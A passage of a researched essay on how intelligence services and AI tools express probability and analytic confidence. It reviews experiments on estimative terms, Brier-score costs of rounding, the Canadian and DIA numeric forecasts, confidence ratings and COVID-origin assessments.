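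The link and the tooltip did poorly mainly because people ignored them. Only 47% of the participants with a link opened the table, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight sentences. In a pilot, only 4 of 12 people noticed the tooltip. The researchers added instructions about it for the main experiment, but still only 46% reported using it. People who used these aids did better than the rest of their groups, but not as well as readers who had the range in brackets. People would probably use the aids even less outside an experiment. These participants had to give a number for every sentence, which gave them a reason to look one up, and someone skimming a report does not have to do that.

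Budescu's climate surveys ranked the formats in much the same way, but with lower agreement. Wintle and colleagues report that 21% of best estimates fell inside the IPCC's ranges when readers had no definition, 19% when they had a table and 30% when the range was printed in the sentence. Agreement with ICD 203 was much higher in every format, probably in part because its bands don't overlap and are closer to ordinary usage. The subject and participants also differed, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the scale. Printing both ends of the range also seems to help. Wintle and colleagues cite a finding that readers stay closer to the intended meaning when they see "66–100%" than when they see only "> 66%".

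Some participants surely copied the numbers in the brackets, so this may not test whether they understood the terms. But copying is good enough if the aim is for readers to come away with the probability the writer had in mind. A more serious concern is that 18% of best estimates still fell outside a range printed right beside the term. Some readers may have ignored the range or thought the writer meant something else. People who were better with numbers agreed more closely with the ranges, although the correlation was moderate (0.25, where 1 would be perfect).

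Printing the range also lets a writer be more precise than the term alone allows. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let authors print a narrower range than the default if the evidence supports it. If "likely" normally means 60–85%, they could write "likely (65–75%)". Narrower ranges would also let an American analyst show a change within one band, by writing "unlikely (20–25%)" one month and "unlikely (40–45%)" the next.

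### Can writers and readers learn a standard?

Supporters of standards can fairly reply to some of these results that a fixed list makes writers commit to one term, which is useful even if some readers misunderstand it. Readers who see the same terms every week might also learn what they mean.

The best-known evidence on writers comes from a Canadian intelligence unit. From 2004 to 2011 its manager, Alan Barnes, promoted putting numbers beside the terms, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". According to Wintle and colleagues, Barnes reported that his analysts resisted at first but got used to the practice, and that it made people pay more attention to the judgements. This is a manager's account of his own unit, with no comparison group, but the analysts' objections lend it some support. Dhami reports that they worried, among other things, that numbers would make it easy for others to test their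 performance, which suggests that they expected to be held to the numbers.

The evidence on readers is weaker and partly discouraging. After the main experiment, Wintle and colleagues asked the same participants what the terms meant to them personally. Those who had just seen the American ranges gave much the same answers as those who had not. The researchers were checking that the earlier task had not influenced these answers, but the result also suggests that a few minutes' exposure doesn't change what people think a term means. Regular readers of intelligence reports get far more exposure, but Dhami notes that people find it hard to suppress a word's everyday meaning, and context still affected the weather forecasters after years of practice.

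Readers have less to learn if an official definition is already close to ordinary usage. Barnes based his unit's scale on research into how people use the terms. When Mandel tested it on students who had never worked with the unit, their average interpretations were close to the intended meanings. But averages can hide disagreement, as they did for the Canadian and British analysts, and students are an imperfect substitute for ministers and commanders. Dhami pointed out in 2018 that nobody knew whether the real customers of American and British intelligence understood the official terms correctly, and finding out would require testing these readers repeatedly over months of normal work.

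### Readers of a chat assistant

A chat assistant can't rely on this kind of learning. Most of its users have never heard of ICD 203, and they see no table of definitions. The closest match in these experiments is the group that Wintle and colleagues gave only the terms. In that group, 41% of best estimates were outside the official bands. The share could be higher for an assistant's users, because one conversation may move from the side effects of a medicine to the chance of a delayed train, and the base rate and seriousness of the event change each time.

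It would be better to print the range in the sentence, as in "likely (55–80%)", than to link each term to a definition or show it in a tooltip, because about half of the participants never used either one. Printing the range also makes the choice between the American and British standards less important, since users can see what "unlikely" is supposed to mean without knowing which standard the developers adopted. It also helps an assistant that answers in many languages, because "55–80%" needs no translation, while someone translating "likely" has to find a word that readers of the other language take to mean roughly the same thing.

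Giving numbers matters most at the ends of the scale. If an assistant tells a patient that a serious side effect is a "remote chance," the patient may imagine a much larger risk than the 1–5% range in the American standard, since even professional analysts put the term at around 20% on average. For risks of this size, the assistant should always give the number. Reporting a 2% risk as "1–5%" is still rather vague, so a narrower range would be better where the evidence supports one.

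Printing a range beside a term does less to offset the term's direction, meaning whether it emphasizes that the outcome may happen or that it may not. If a treatment has a 30% chance of working, "unlikely to work (25–35%)" still sounds discouraging and "some chance of working (25–35%)" still sounds hopeful. Developers can at least make the wording consistent, for example by having the assistant always state the probability of the outcome the user asked about and always use the same term for the same probability. Otherwise, two patients with the same odds could get different advice because of the wording alone.

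## Would numbers serve readers better than words?

Readers understand an estimative term best when its range appears beside it, so a service could go further and give only the number. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that a force of Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in a report that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount that the report's author expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy took it as favourable odds and approved the landing at the Bay of Pigs, which failed.

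Intelligence services have mostly kept to words all the same, chiefly because they fear that numbers look too precise.

### What rounding to a few terms costs

The usual measure of accuracy here is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, averaged over cases:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of cases. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event 60% scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. A forecaster who answers 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

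Suppose a calibrated tool estimates a probability p, but the reader interprets it as q. The reader's expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is uncertainty the reader could not have avoided, and the second is the loss from using q instead of p.

Under ICD 203, estimates of 56% and 79% both become "likely". A reader who knows the band and assumes its midpoint will take either one as 67.5%. That is 11.5 points from each estimate, so the expected Brier score worsens by 0.115², or about 0.013. For the 79% estimate, it rises from 0.166 to 0.179. This loss is close to the largest possible within the band. If estimates were spread evenly from 55% to 80%, the average loss would be only 0.005.

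A small loss in the score can still mean a wrong decision. An officer might send a convoy down a road only if the probability that it is clear is at least 70%. If the officer reads "likely" as 67.5%, the convoy stays back whether the analyst's estimate was 56% or 79%, and at 79% that is the wrong decision. The officer makes the same mistake for every estimate from 70% to 80%, which is two-fifths of the band. An officer with a threshold of 50% would decide correctly anywhere in the band, because every estimate in it is above 50%. Writers rarely know every reader's threshold, but a number lets each reader apply their own.

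Friedman and colleagues measured the loss using forecasts from a tournament that IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research body, ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a research team, recruited the volunteers who made the forecasts. The questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions, all stated as percentages. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its band and recalculated the Brier scores. The table gives the average increase in the score, so higher percentages mean that rounding lost more accuracy. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of forecasters in each year.

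| Forecasters | Original Brier score | ICD 203 bands | Seven equal bands | Three equal bands | Two equal bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The two-band column corresponds to reports that use only phrases such as "we judge", from which readers learn little more than that a statement is probably true. The three-band column corresponds to reports whose readers have to infer the likelihood from "low", "moderate" or "high confidence".

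For forecasters as a whole, the loss from the ICD 203 bands is real but tiny, roughly 0.001 on a score of 0.153, and an agency could reasonably accept it. The best forecasters lose more, but the biggest percentages exaggerate their loss because their scores were often close to zero to begin with. A forecaster who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Moving that forecast to about 17%, the middle of the lowest of three equal bands, worsens the score to 0.028, which is about seventy times as high but still good.

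The ICD 203 scale does much better than seven equal bands because its outermost bands are narrow. Nearly a fifth of forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, and many of the superforecasters' gains came from the ends of the scale. Ordinary forecasters were less reliable there. Their median score improved slightly when the researchers rounded their most extreme forecasts, which suggests that some of them had been too sure.

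These data give little support to Kent's division of analysts into poets and mathematicians. With forecasting skill held constant, education and numeracy did not predict how finely people could usefully divide the scale. An hour's training in probabilistic reasoning and working in a team did.

The study is limited as evidence about words. The forecasters were volunteers, they forecast on average 76 days before the question closed, and none of them wrote in estimative terms. The rounding also represents an ideal reader who knows every band and always picks the midpoint. Real readers' interpretations vary far more, so these figures are closer to the minimum loss of accuracy from using words than to the full loss.

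### The argument for fewer terms

Some practitioners want a coarser scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst proposes four broad categories in place of the seven in ICD 203. The analyst recalls debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely" when "likely" would have been enough for the customer, and reports having written and edited thousands of assessments, only a tiny percentage of which used the ICD 203 framework. This is one person's recollection, but it deserves some weight because a scale that analysts ignore doesn't help readers.

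The author also argues that ICD 203 asks for judgements in steps of five percentage points, and that no human or language model could be so precise. The directive requires less precision than that, because "likely" and "unlikely" each cover 25 points. People also seem comfortable with finer steps than seven terms allow. In the tournament, forecasters could enter any percentage, and about three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five. Superforecasters could usefully divide the scale into about eleven bands on average.

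Some of the tournament's results support the author. On 58% of the questions, Friedman and colleagues detected no loss from rounding to seven bands or fewer, but they had deliberately chosen a test that would understate the value of precision.

Using fewer terms would do the most damage at the ends of the scale. The proposed scale uses "unlikely" for anything under 30%, which puts a 2% risk of disaster under the same word as a 28% risk. People find seven categories difficult to weigh, but software can sort estimates into a hundred categories as easily as four. The author asked ChatGPT how likely a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine was on the proposed scale, got the answer "Possible (30–50%)", and recommends that analysts use such answers as material to argue with. A single percentage would have given analysts more to argue with, and someone could have scored it against the outcome later.

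### A unit that used numbers

The best evidence on professional analysts comes from the Canadian unit where Alan Barnes had numbers put beside the terms. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined forecasts made from March 2005 to December 2011 by the unit's 15 analysts, who covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts gave each forecast one of nine values from 0/10 to 10/10. Two experts from outside the unit then determined what had happened, and 1,514 forecasts had clear outcomes.

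The Brier score for these forecasts was 0.074. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the overall share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. About 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they put above 50% happened more often than they had stated, and events they put below 50% happened less often. On average, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 12.7 percentage points.

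An organisation can correct a consistent error like this. Mandel and Barnes moved each forecast to a more extreme value on the unit's own scale, so that 75% became 90% and 25% became 10%, which reduced the average error to 4.6 points. The correction also turned 90% into 100%, a claim of certainty that neither the American nor the British standard has a term for. Mandel and Barnes chose and tested the correction on the same forecasts, so it might work less well on new ones. Even so, nobody could have found the underconfidence if the analysts had written only "likely" and left each reader to interpret it.

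Barnes was studying his own unit, and about a fifth of the numerical forecasts were excluded because their outcomes were unclear. In another group of forecasts, the analysts used words such as "could" or "might" instead of numbers. When the researchers counted these as 50%, the overall score rose only to 0.097. The study didn't compare these analysts with others who used words alone, so it can't show that writing numbers made anyone more accurate. It does show that experienced people can make informative numerical forecasts of political events without a statistical model.

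The analysts put the numbers in internal versions of the reports but left them out of the finished ones, so most of the unit's readers never saw them. Evidence of how numbers affect readers therefore has to come from experiments.

### Words, numbers or both

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, added a condition missing from earlier experiments, in which readers saw only numbers. They showed the NATO scale to adults in Canada and the United States, then gave them an invented intelligence assessment about 1,000 displaced civilians. Some read that it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half of the civilians would survive (or die). Others saw the term with its NATO range, and others saw only the range. All estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. The table covers the 902 people who had seen the full scale with its ranges.

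| Format | Best estimates inside the NATO band | Estimates of 49–51% |
|---|---|---|
| Term only | 40% | 37% |
| Term and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

Adding the term to the range did not change how many readers understood the probability, but far fewer understood it when they saw only the term, even though everyone had just seen the scale. Among people who saw only terms, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were almost the same, both close to 50%.

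The wording of the scenario may partly explain that last result. The sentence was about "half of these civilians", and "half" was the only quantity in it for readers in the term-only group. Some of them may have reported the share of civilians instead of the probability. However, the numerical formats still did better when the researchers excluded everyone who had answered about 50%.

Misreading a term can reduce accuracy much more than rounding a number does. In the term-only group, best estimates were on average 21 points from the middle of the band. If the analyst's calibrated estimate is at the midpoint, an average error of that size adds at least 0.04 to the reader's expected Brier score. Rounding evenly spread estimates to the midpoint of a NATO band 30 points wide adds less than 0.01. The bigger problem with words is therefore that readers do not share the writer's definitions, and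 a finer scale of terms would not fix that.

Vague terms also let readers' own opinions affect how they interpret a report. In one study, people read American intelligence reports and translated the reports' predictions into probabilities. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* points out that these probabilities correlated strongly with those people's own forecasts. A reader who already expects a war may see support for that view in wording that reassures another reader.

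Mandel and Irwin go further and recommend dropping the terms. In an experiment they cite, patients greatly overestimated the risk of a cancer treatment's side effects when a word such as "common" accompanied the figure "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated it less when the figure stood alone. They also argue that a printed range can confuse readers. "Unlikely (20–45%)" defines the American term, but readers could think the analysts have narrowed the probability down to that range. Printing a range narrower than the term's defined range, as Budescu advised the IPCC to allow, would prevent this.

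### Who prefers which

Researchers have repeatedly found that people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. Words are easier to produce, and according to Mandel and Irwin, they may also appeal to writers because they are hard to check. Even writers who have numbers may not use them. In one study of tweets by the US National Weather Service, 99.9% of the forecasts that expressed a probability used words.

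Some writers choose words over numbers because vagueness can help them persuade. An adviser who wants a minister to act, but thinks the chance of success is only 57%, can write "likely" and hope that the minister thinks of 75%. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) found that senders use words strategically when they have an incentive to persuade, in experiments with online participants and with academics writing to policymakers.

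Numbers make a source look better only in some cases. Collins and Mandel found in their experiments that when a low-probability forecast proved inaccurate, forecasters who had used a number kept more credibility than those who had used words, but they kept less when it proved accurate. For high probabilities, the format made no difference. This research therefore gives no clear guidance to a service choosing a format to protect its reputation.

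### False precision

The most serious argument for words is that a number can look more exact than the judgement behind it. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading intelligence textbook, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance except the analyst's greater conviction. If the source is calibrated, statements given a 7-in-10 chance will prove true ten more times in every hundred. But readers seldom know whether an analyst is calibrated, and they may treat a hunch of 70% like the output of a tested model.

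The Defense Intelligence Agency's 1976 trial of percentages might have tested this concern. Pressure for it came largely from the Pentagon, where Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth had complained about phrases such as "it is believed". General Samuel Wilson, who took over the agency that May, thought analysts could use percentages if weather forecasters could. In the agency's survey, readers who favoured percentages said the figures increased their confidence in its judgements and made briefings more credible. The critics had feared this, since nobody had established that the judgements deserved more confidence.

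The archives don't show definitively why the practice ended, but Marchio finds several likely reasons. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Wilson's successor, Eugene Tighe, had already doubted that explicit statements of uncertainty were feasible or useful. In a study published in April 1977, based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence, users seemed satisfied with words like "probably" and never mentioned the numerical scales as a model. A government review in 1978 did record praise for the percentages from one Pentagon office, but demand for them was evidently limited.

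The agency had two training centres develop courses on assessing and expressing uncertainty, but the percentages did not always work well. Don Mathis, an analyst who worked on the reports, blamed insufficient training in some cases and the failure to track consistently whether judgements had been accurate. Unlike a weather forecaster, who finds out the next day whether it rained, the agency lacked a consistent record of its accuracy and could not tell whether its percentages were falsely precise or worth keeping. In January 2015 it told its analysts that it did not condone the use of percentages to express likelihood.

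*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) directly tested the objection that numbers create an illusion of rigour, using survey experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 members of the public. Numbers made participants less willing to support the proposed actions and more open to gathering information first. If numbers created such an illusion, readers who received them should have been more willing to approve a risky action, or given analysts' judgements too much weight in either direction, or seen less need for further information.

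This is good evidence against the usual form of the objection, though it comes from hypothetical decisions. It also doesn't prove that numbers lead to better decisions, since a cautious reader who always asks for more information can miss a good but brief opportunity.

However, when respondents in the same experiments had to estimate probabilities themselves, those who used numbers were more overconfident than those who used words, especially if their judgement was poor to begin with. The Canadian analysts were underconfident, but they were specialists whose managers reviewed their forecasts. A service that introduces numbers without training its analysts and showing them how accurate they have been should expect some of them to sound too certain.

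Writers can also match a number's precision to their evidence. "About 70%" is less precise than "71%", and "60–80%" is less precise still. Mandel and Irwin favour ranges because a writer can widen or narrow them to fit the case. A defined term has a fixed range, so "likely" means 55–80% in an American report whether the analyst can place the probability within five points or only within forty.

### When one estimate feeds another

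Words also make it harder to combine several judgements. Suppose an attack can go ahead only if a brigade is at full strength, it has enough fuel and a mountain pass is open. Three AI tools each assess one of these conditions and report that it is "likely" to hold. If the conditions are independent, the probability that all three hold is the product of their probabilities. The American band for "likely" runs from 55% to 80%, so the result could range from 0.55³, about 17%, to 0.80³, about 51%.

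Depending on the original numbers, the correct American term for the conclusion could be "very unlikely", "unlikely" or "roughly even chance". It can't be "likely", because even the highest result is below 55%. A language model that reads the three reports and summarises them as "an attack is likely" will be wrong in every case, though the summary will look faithful to its sources. If the tools had passed on numbers, the next program could have calculated the probability, which is 49% if each tool reported 79% and 18% if each reported 56%.

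People find this hard too. Mandel and Irwin describe an experiment in which participants had to average and multiply probabilities. Skill with numbers helped those who received the probabilities as figures, but not those who received them as words. Messages also lose accuracy when people repeat them. A conference poster by Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) reported that numbers were more likely than words to pass on the uncertainty in official messages accurately.

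However, exact arithmetic doesn't make the inputs correct. If each of the three tools reports 80% but its statements come true only 70% of the time, the calculated result is 51% and the true figure is 34%, so a ten-point error in each tool becomes a seventeen-point error in the conclusion. Multiplication also gives the wrong answer if the conditions are connected, as when the same commander controls both the fuel and the brigade's readiness. Tools that feed one another should therefore exchange numbers, along with a record of how well the tools have been tested.

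### The British reason for avoiding numbers

PHIA prefers terms to numbers because most judgements have little quantitative data behind them. The economist John Maynard Keynes had earlier held that there was no scientific basis for calculating probabilities in such cases. The forecasting results weaken this argument even for people. Most of the tournament's questions did not suit statistical models, and the Canadian analysts relied on expertise and discussion, yet the numbers from both groups carried information that coarser wording would have lost. The argument is still reasonable for questions about events many years ahead, since neither study tested such forecasts.

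Machine judgements often start as numbers. An image classifier, for example, may produce a score of 0.79, which has to be converted if the report is to use the word "likely". If the developers have tested the classifier on similar images and about 79% of labels with that score were correct, the number has the quantitative basis that PHIA finds missing in most human judgements. Reporting only "likely" would then leave out information without making the report more honest.

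The British reason does apply to a number that is not calibrated. If only 70% of the labels that a classifier scores at 0.93 are correct, the score is falsely precise, and converting it to "very likely" would not fix the error. The developers could correct the score, much as Mandel and Barnes corrected the Canadian forecasts, but they would have to repeat the test when the material changes. A score calibrated on summer photographs of desert roads may not be calibrated on snow.

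A percentage in a language model's answer also needs to be checked against outcomes. The model can write "70%" with or without relevant data behind it, so only such a check can show how reliable the figure is. The number of statements checked limits how precise the figure should be. To confirm that statements given 70% come true 70% of the time, to within about five percentage points either way, testers need roughly 320 such statements with known outcomes. With a record of that size, a model could justifiably write "about 70%", but not "71.3%".

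## What does a rating of analytic confidence add, and could a machine give one?

A likelihood of 60% may come from a hundred past cases or from five, and a reader who sees only "60%" or "likely" can't tell which. Analysts can show the difference by rating their analytic confidence as high, moderate or low.

*Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) quotes the American definitions of confidence from a 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. These definitions are mainly about sources. "High confidence" meant that the analysts had high-quality information. "Moderate" meant that the information was plausible and came from credible sources, but lacked the quality or corroboration for a higher rating. "Low" meant that the information was too fragmentary or poorly corroborated to support solid inferences.

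The British definition is broader. PHIA describes analytic confidence as the soundness and stability of the foundations of a likelihood assessment, and has analysts judge it against three criteria. "Information Base" covers the information and sources behind the assessment, and "Analytical Rigour" covers how the analysts examined them. "Complexity & Volatility" covers the subject itself, including how quickly the situation is changing. An analyst with excellent sources inside a government might therefore reasonably decide against a high rating if that government could fall next week.

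British analysts also write a statement that explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgement and, where appropriate, what would increase their confidence. This statement is arguably more useful than the rating, because PHIA's guidance doesn't explain how strength on one criterion offsets weakness on another. Two judgements rated "moderate" could therefore have different weaknesses. One might depend on old reports about a stable country, and the other on fresh reports about a crisis. Someone reading the first judgement should ask for newer reports, while someone reading the second should expect it to change soon.

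### Why the American ratings confuse readers

A paper by researchers at the National Intelligence University, which belongs to the American intelligence agencies, concludes that the agencies should consider refining or replacing their confidence levels because no guidance had ever clearly defined them (ODNI, 2024). The paper covers information up to April 2019, and ODNI released it in 2024 with some names removed.

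In the 1950s, American analysts used "confidence" for the margin of error in estimated numbers, such as Soviet production figures. Kent's 1964 essay on estimative terms didn't discuss it. In 1984, after a contentious estimate on Soviet chemical weapons, a committee drew up a "Confidence Level Table" that actually matched expressions of likelihood to ranges of probability. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons gave levels of confidence without defining them. It stated with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, point out that "high confidence" could have meant a likelihood of 90%, or a likelihood of 60% on which most analysts agreed.

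The first version of ICD 203, in 2007, required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain the basis for it, but again gave no definition. Most agencies adopted the same three levels but disagreed about the criteria. All gave the most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how difficult the question was, or whether an adversary might be deceiving them.

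In 2013, after senior readers complained, ODNI official Robert Cardillo directed the writers of the most prominent products to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements. ICD 203 adopted this rule in 2015. According to the university's researchers, the confusion continued, and agencies were still issuing new guidance in 2018. Analysts also seemed to default to "moderate" in most products, and readers learn very little from a rating given to nearly everything.

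Norwegian officers and analysts have had similar trouble. For *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, Isaksen and McNaught (2019) interviewed ten consumers of military intelligence, most of them generals or admirals, and eight analysts. The participants generally found it difficult to think analytically about uncertainty, and the analysts had no established way to derive a consistent confidence rating. This was a small group from one country, but it suggests that the problem goes beyond poor American drafting.

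The university's researchers set out four options:

- **Reinforce** the present levels by writing one clear definition and testing it with analysts from across the agencies before adopting it.
- **Refine** the idea itself, which came from statistics and lost its formulas when intelligence analysts adopted it.
- **Replace** the levels with some other way of expressing uncertainty.
- **Do nothing.**

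The researchers doubted the first option because it depends on the idea being sound and only the guidance being bad. They did not choose among the others and asked readers for their views.

### The case for keeping likelihood and confidence separate

Friedman and Zeckhauser had also criticised how the agencies used confidence levels, but they argued that readers need both scales. The 2007 Iran estimate said that Iran was "unlikely" to be able to produce enough enriched uranium for a weapon by 2013. They show that this could mean a 10% or a 40% chance, and that the analysts could have had reliable information about Iran's technical problems or been speculating. A president told "10%, high confidence" might reasonably turn to other matters, while one told "40%, low confidence" would probably want more intelligence quickly.

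The Iran estimate explained the difference between the two scales at the front, but its key judgements used "confidence" 19 times to convey how likely something was, and never gave both a likelihood and a level of confidence for the same judgement. Friedman and Zeckhauser think this happens when analysts see their job as finding the right answer, and so assume that more evidence always means more certainty. But an analyst can have excellent evidence that the odds are even, as with a fair coin.

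In their later paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser divide analytic confidence into three parts. The first is the reliability of the available evidence, or how much a judgement depends on facts about the case rather than the analyst's prior assumptions. The second is the range of reasonable opinion, or how much sensible people could disagree. The third is responsiveness to new information, or how much the analysts expect their estimate to change if they keep working.

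Responsiveness mattered in the search for Osama bin Laden. In late 2010, American officials thought he might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and President Obama asked them to gather more information. By the following spring they had run out of practical ways to do so. When Obama asked his advisers for the odds that bin Laden was there, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%, while the agency's deputy director said 60%. Obama ordered the raid despite this disagreement and the circumstantial evidence. There was little more to learn by waiting, and bin Laden might have left.

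Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether people can use these distinctions. They gave 223 national security professionals three hypothetical decisions, such as whether to raid a compound where hostages might be held. The descriptions independently varied the likelihood (60% or 75% in the hostage case) and each part of confidence. Each of these factors affected the answers in sensible ways. When analysts said their estimate was unlikely to change, disagreement among them raised participants' average support for waiting from 4.3 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale. When analysts said it could change substantially, participants favoured waiting whether or not the analysts disagreed.

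The researchers also asked 1,000 members of the public to make political forecasts and rate each part of their confidence on a five-point scale. Respondents gave all three parts the same rating only 17% of the time, and the ratings differed in consistent ways from one question to another. For example, people thought they had good evidence about Hillary Clinton's chances in the 2016 election but thought that reasonable people could disagree.

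These experiments support giving readers three separate pieces of information more than they support giving a single rating. Neither tested whether adding "low confidence" to a report helps anyone. They are therefore best read as an argument for refining the American confidence levels. The British written statement already has room for all three pieces.

### The origin of COVID-19

American agencies have disagreed about whether the pandemic began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident. The table combines ODNI's 2021 summary, ProPublica's account of the FBI's and Department of Energy's positions, and Fortune's (2025) report of the CIA's announcement.

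| Agency | More likely origin | Analytic confidence | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIC and four unnamed agencies | infected animal | low | 2021 |
| FBI | laboratory | moderate | 2021 |
| Department of Energy | laboratory | low | 2023 |
| CIA | laboratory | low | 2025 |

None of these judgements gives a likelihood beyond "more likely" or "most likely". The CIA could have put a laboratory origin at 51% or 79%, and a reader can't tell which from "low confidence". A reader could also take the phrase to mean that the CIA thought a laboratory origin improbable, which is the opposite of its judgement. ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* didn't help readers separate confidence from likelihood. It reported that most agencies "assess with low confidence" that the virus "probably was not genetically engineered", although ICD 203 prohibits combining the two in one sentence.

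CP24 (2025) reported that the CIA's low confidence suggested the evidence was "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory". These are three different problems. Collecting more evidence could fix a deficiency, for example, but might only add to the contradictions.

Friedman and Zeckhauser's three parts make the case clearer. The agencies lacked decisive evidence, so reliability was poor. The range of reasonable opinion was wide, and ODNI said in 2023 that the agencies differed mostly in how they weighed the intelligence, the scientific publications and the gaps in both. The CIA's 2025 judgement did not come from new intelligence.

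Responsiveness is harder to assess. *The Lab-Leak Memos* (Hart, 2026), a newsletter article that favours the laboratory explanation, quotes a 2023 intelligence memo released after a lawsuit. According to the memo, evidence that a Chinese laboratory had held the virus or a close relative would significantly support a laboratory origin. But for the first two gaps it listed, the NIC recorded "No specific action planned". If the quotations are representative, one discovery could have changed the judgement a great deal, but the agencies had little prospect of making it. A minister deciding whether to tighten laboratory safety rules would have had no reason to wait for a firmer answer, but could not have learned that from a rating of "low" alone.

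### How far one new case moves an estimate

Responsiveness is also the easiest part of confidence to calculate, at least for events that recur. Suppose an analyst wants to know how likely an armoured unit is to leave its base within a week of taking on fuel. The estimate is 60% if the unit left after 60 of 100 recorded refuellings, and it is also 60% if there are only five records and the unit left after three.

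Statisticians can describe these two states of knowledge with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which is a curve showing how plausible each possible value of the true rate is. Here a is the number of cases in which the unit left, and b is the number in which it stayed. The estimate is the average of the curve, a/(a + b). The first analyst's distribution is Beta(60, 40), and the second's is Beta(3, 2).

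The unit now takes on fuel again and stays where it is. Each analyst adds one to b:

| | Before | After one contrary case | Range containing the true rate with 90% probability, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(60, 40) | 60/100 = 60% | 60/101 = 59.4% | about 52–68% |
| Beta(3, 2) | 3/5 = 60% | 3/6 = 50% | about 25–90% |

The first estimate barely changes and remains "likely" on both countries' scales. The second falls to "roughly even chance" under ICD 203, and into the gap between terms at 50% on the British Yardstick.

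By standard decision theory, a commander who must act immediately should treat the two estimates alike, since both give a 60% chance. The number of records behind each estimate matters if the commander can wait. Suppose the commander will reinforce the border if the chance of movement is at least 55%. With only five records, one more observation could reverse the decision, so waiting for it may be worthwhile. With 100 records, reversing the decision would take ten contrary cases in a row.

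Most intelligence questions don't come with a count of similar cases, and even when they do, the count can mislead. A hundred reports that all repeat one informant's story may deserve hardly more weight than one. If a military unit gets a new commander, the old records may no longer apply. Most of the difficulty for an analyst lies in deciding how much weight to give each case before doing the arithmetic.

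### Two meanings of "confidence"

A classifier's confidence score is at best a likelihood, which is different from analytic confidence. Even if the score is calibrated, an officer can't tell from it how much the classifier has been tested. Two classifiers could both output 0.93 when one has had 10,000 relevant tests and the other has had ten.

Because both fields use the word "confidence", engineers and intelligence officers can misread each other's ratings. An officer may take a model's high score as a sign of strong evidence. An engineer loading intelligence reports into a database may treat confidence as probability and convert low, moderate and high to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The CIA judged with low confidence that a laboratory origin for COVID-19 was more likely than the alternative, but the database would list that origin as 20% likely. Another program could combine this figure with others,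 and nobody reading the final result would see the error.

Such mistakes would be less likely if developers reserved the word "confidence" for the rating of a judgement's basis.

### Can something be almost certain with low confidence?

Researchers at the National Intelligence University give an invented example in which analysts judge that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but have low confidence in that judgement. ODNI's released text calls this combination "nonsensical" because the factors that determine one scale, whether likelihood or confidence, are equally important for the other.

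This argument is persuasive for an invasion. Invasions are rare on any given day, so analysts need strong evidence to reach 95%, and that evidence should also raise their confidence. The same is true under a beta distribution, even for an analyst who starts with no view either way, a starting point usually written as Beta(1, 1). That analyst needs 18 supporting cases in a row to reach an estimate of 19/20, or 95%.

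But a judgement can also start out close to certainty. A doctor may tell a patient that a rare disease is very unlikely before running any tests, simply because few people have it. Friedman and Zeckhauser quote a similar case from the memoirs of Michael Hayden, who was director of the CIA in 2007. That year he told President Bush that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was of course part of a weapons programme. But the CIA could not find the rest of the programme, such as a plant to reprocess the fuel, so he could offer the judgement only with low confidence. The combination of near-certainty and low confidence made sense to both men, and Bush decided not to strike, because his policy required an imminent threat and the low confidence made a strike difficult to justify.

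A machine can produce the same combination for a worse reason. A classifier trained on summer photographs to recognise tanks, trucks and artillery might be given a picture of a combine harvester covered in snow. Many classifiers divide a total score of 1 among their labels, and this one has no label for anything else. It could easily give "tank" 0.99, which would mean only that the picture matched "tank" far better than "truck" or "artillery". A separate check might correctly show that the picture is unlike anything in the training data.

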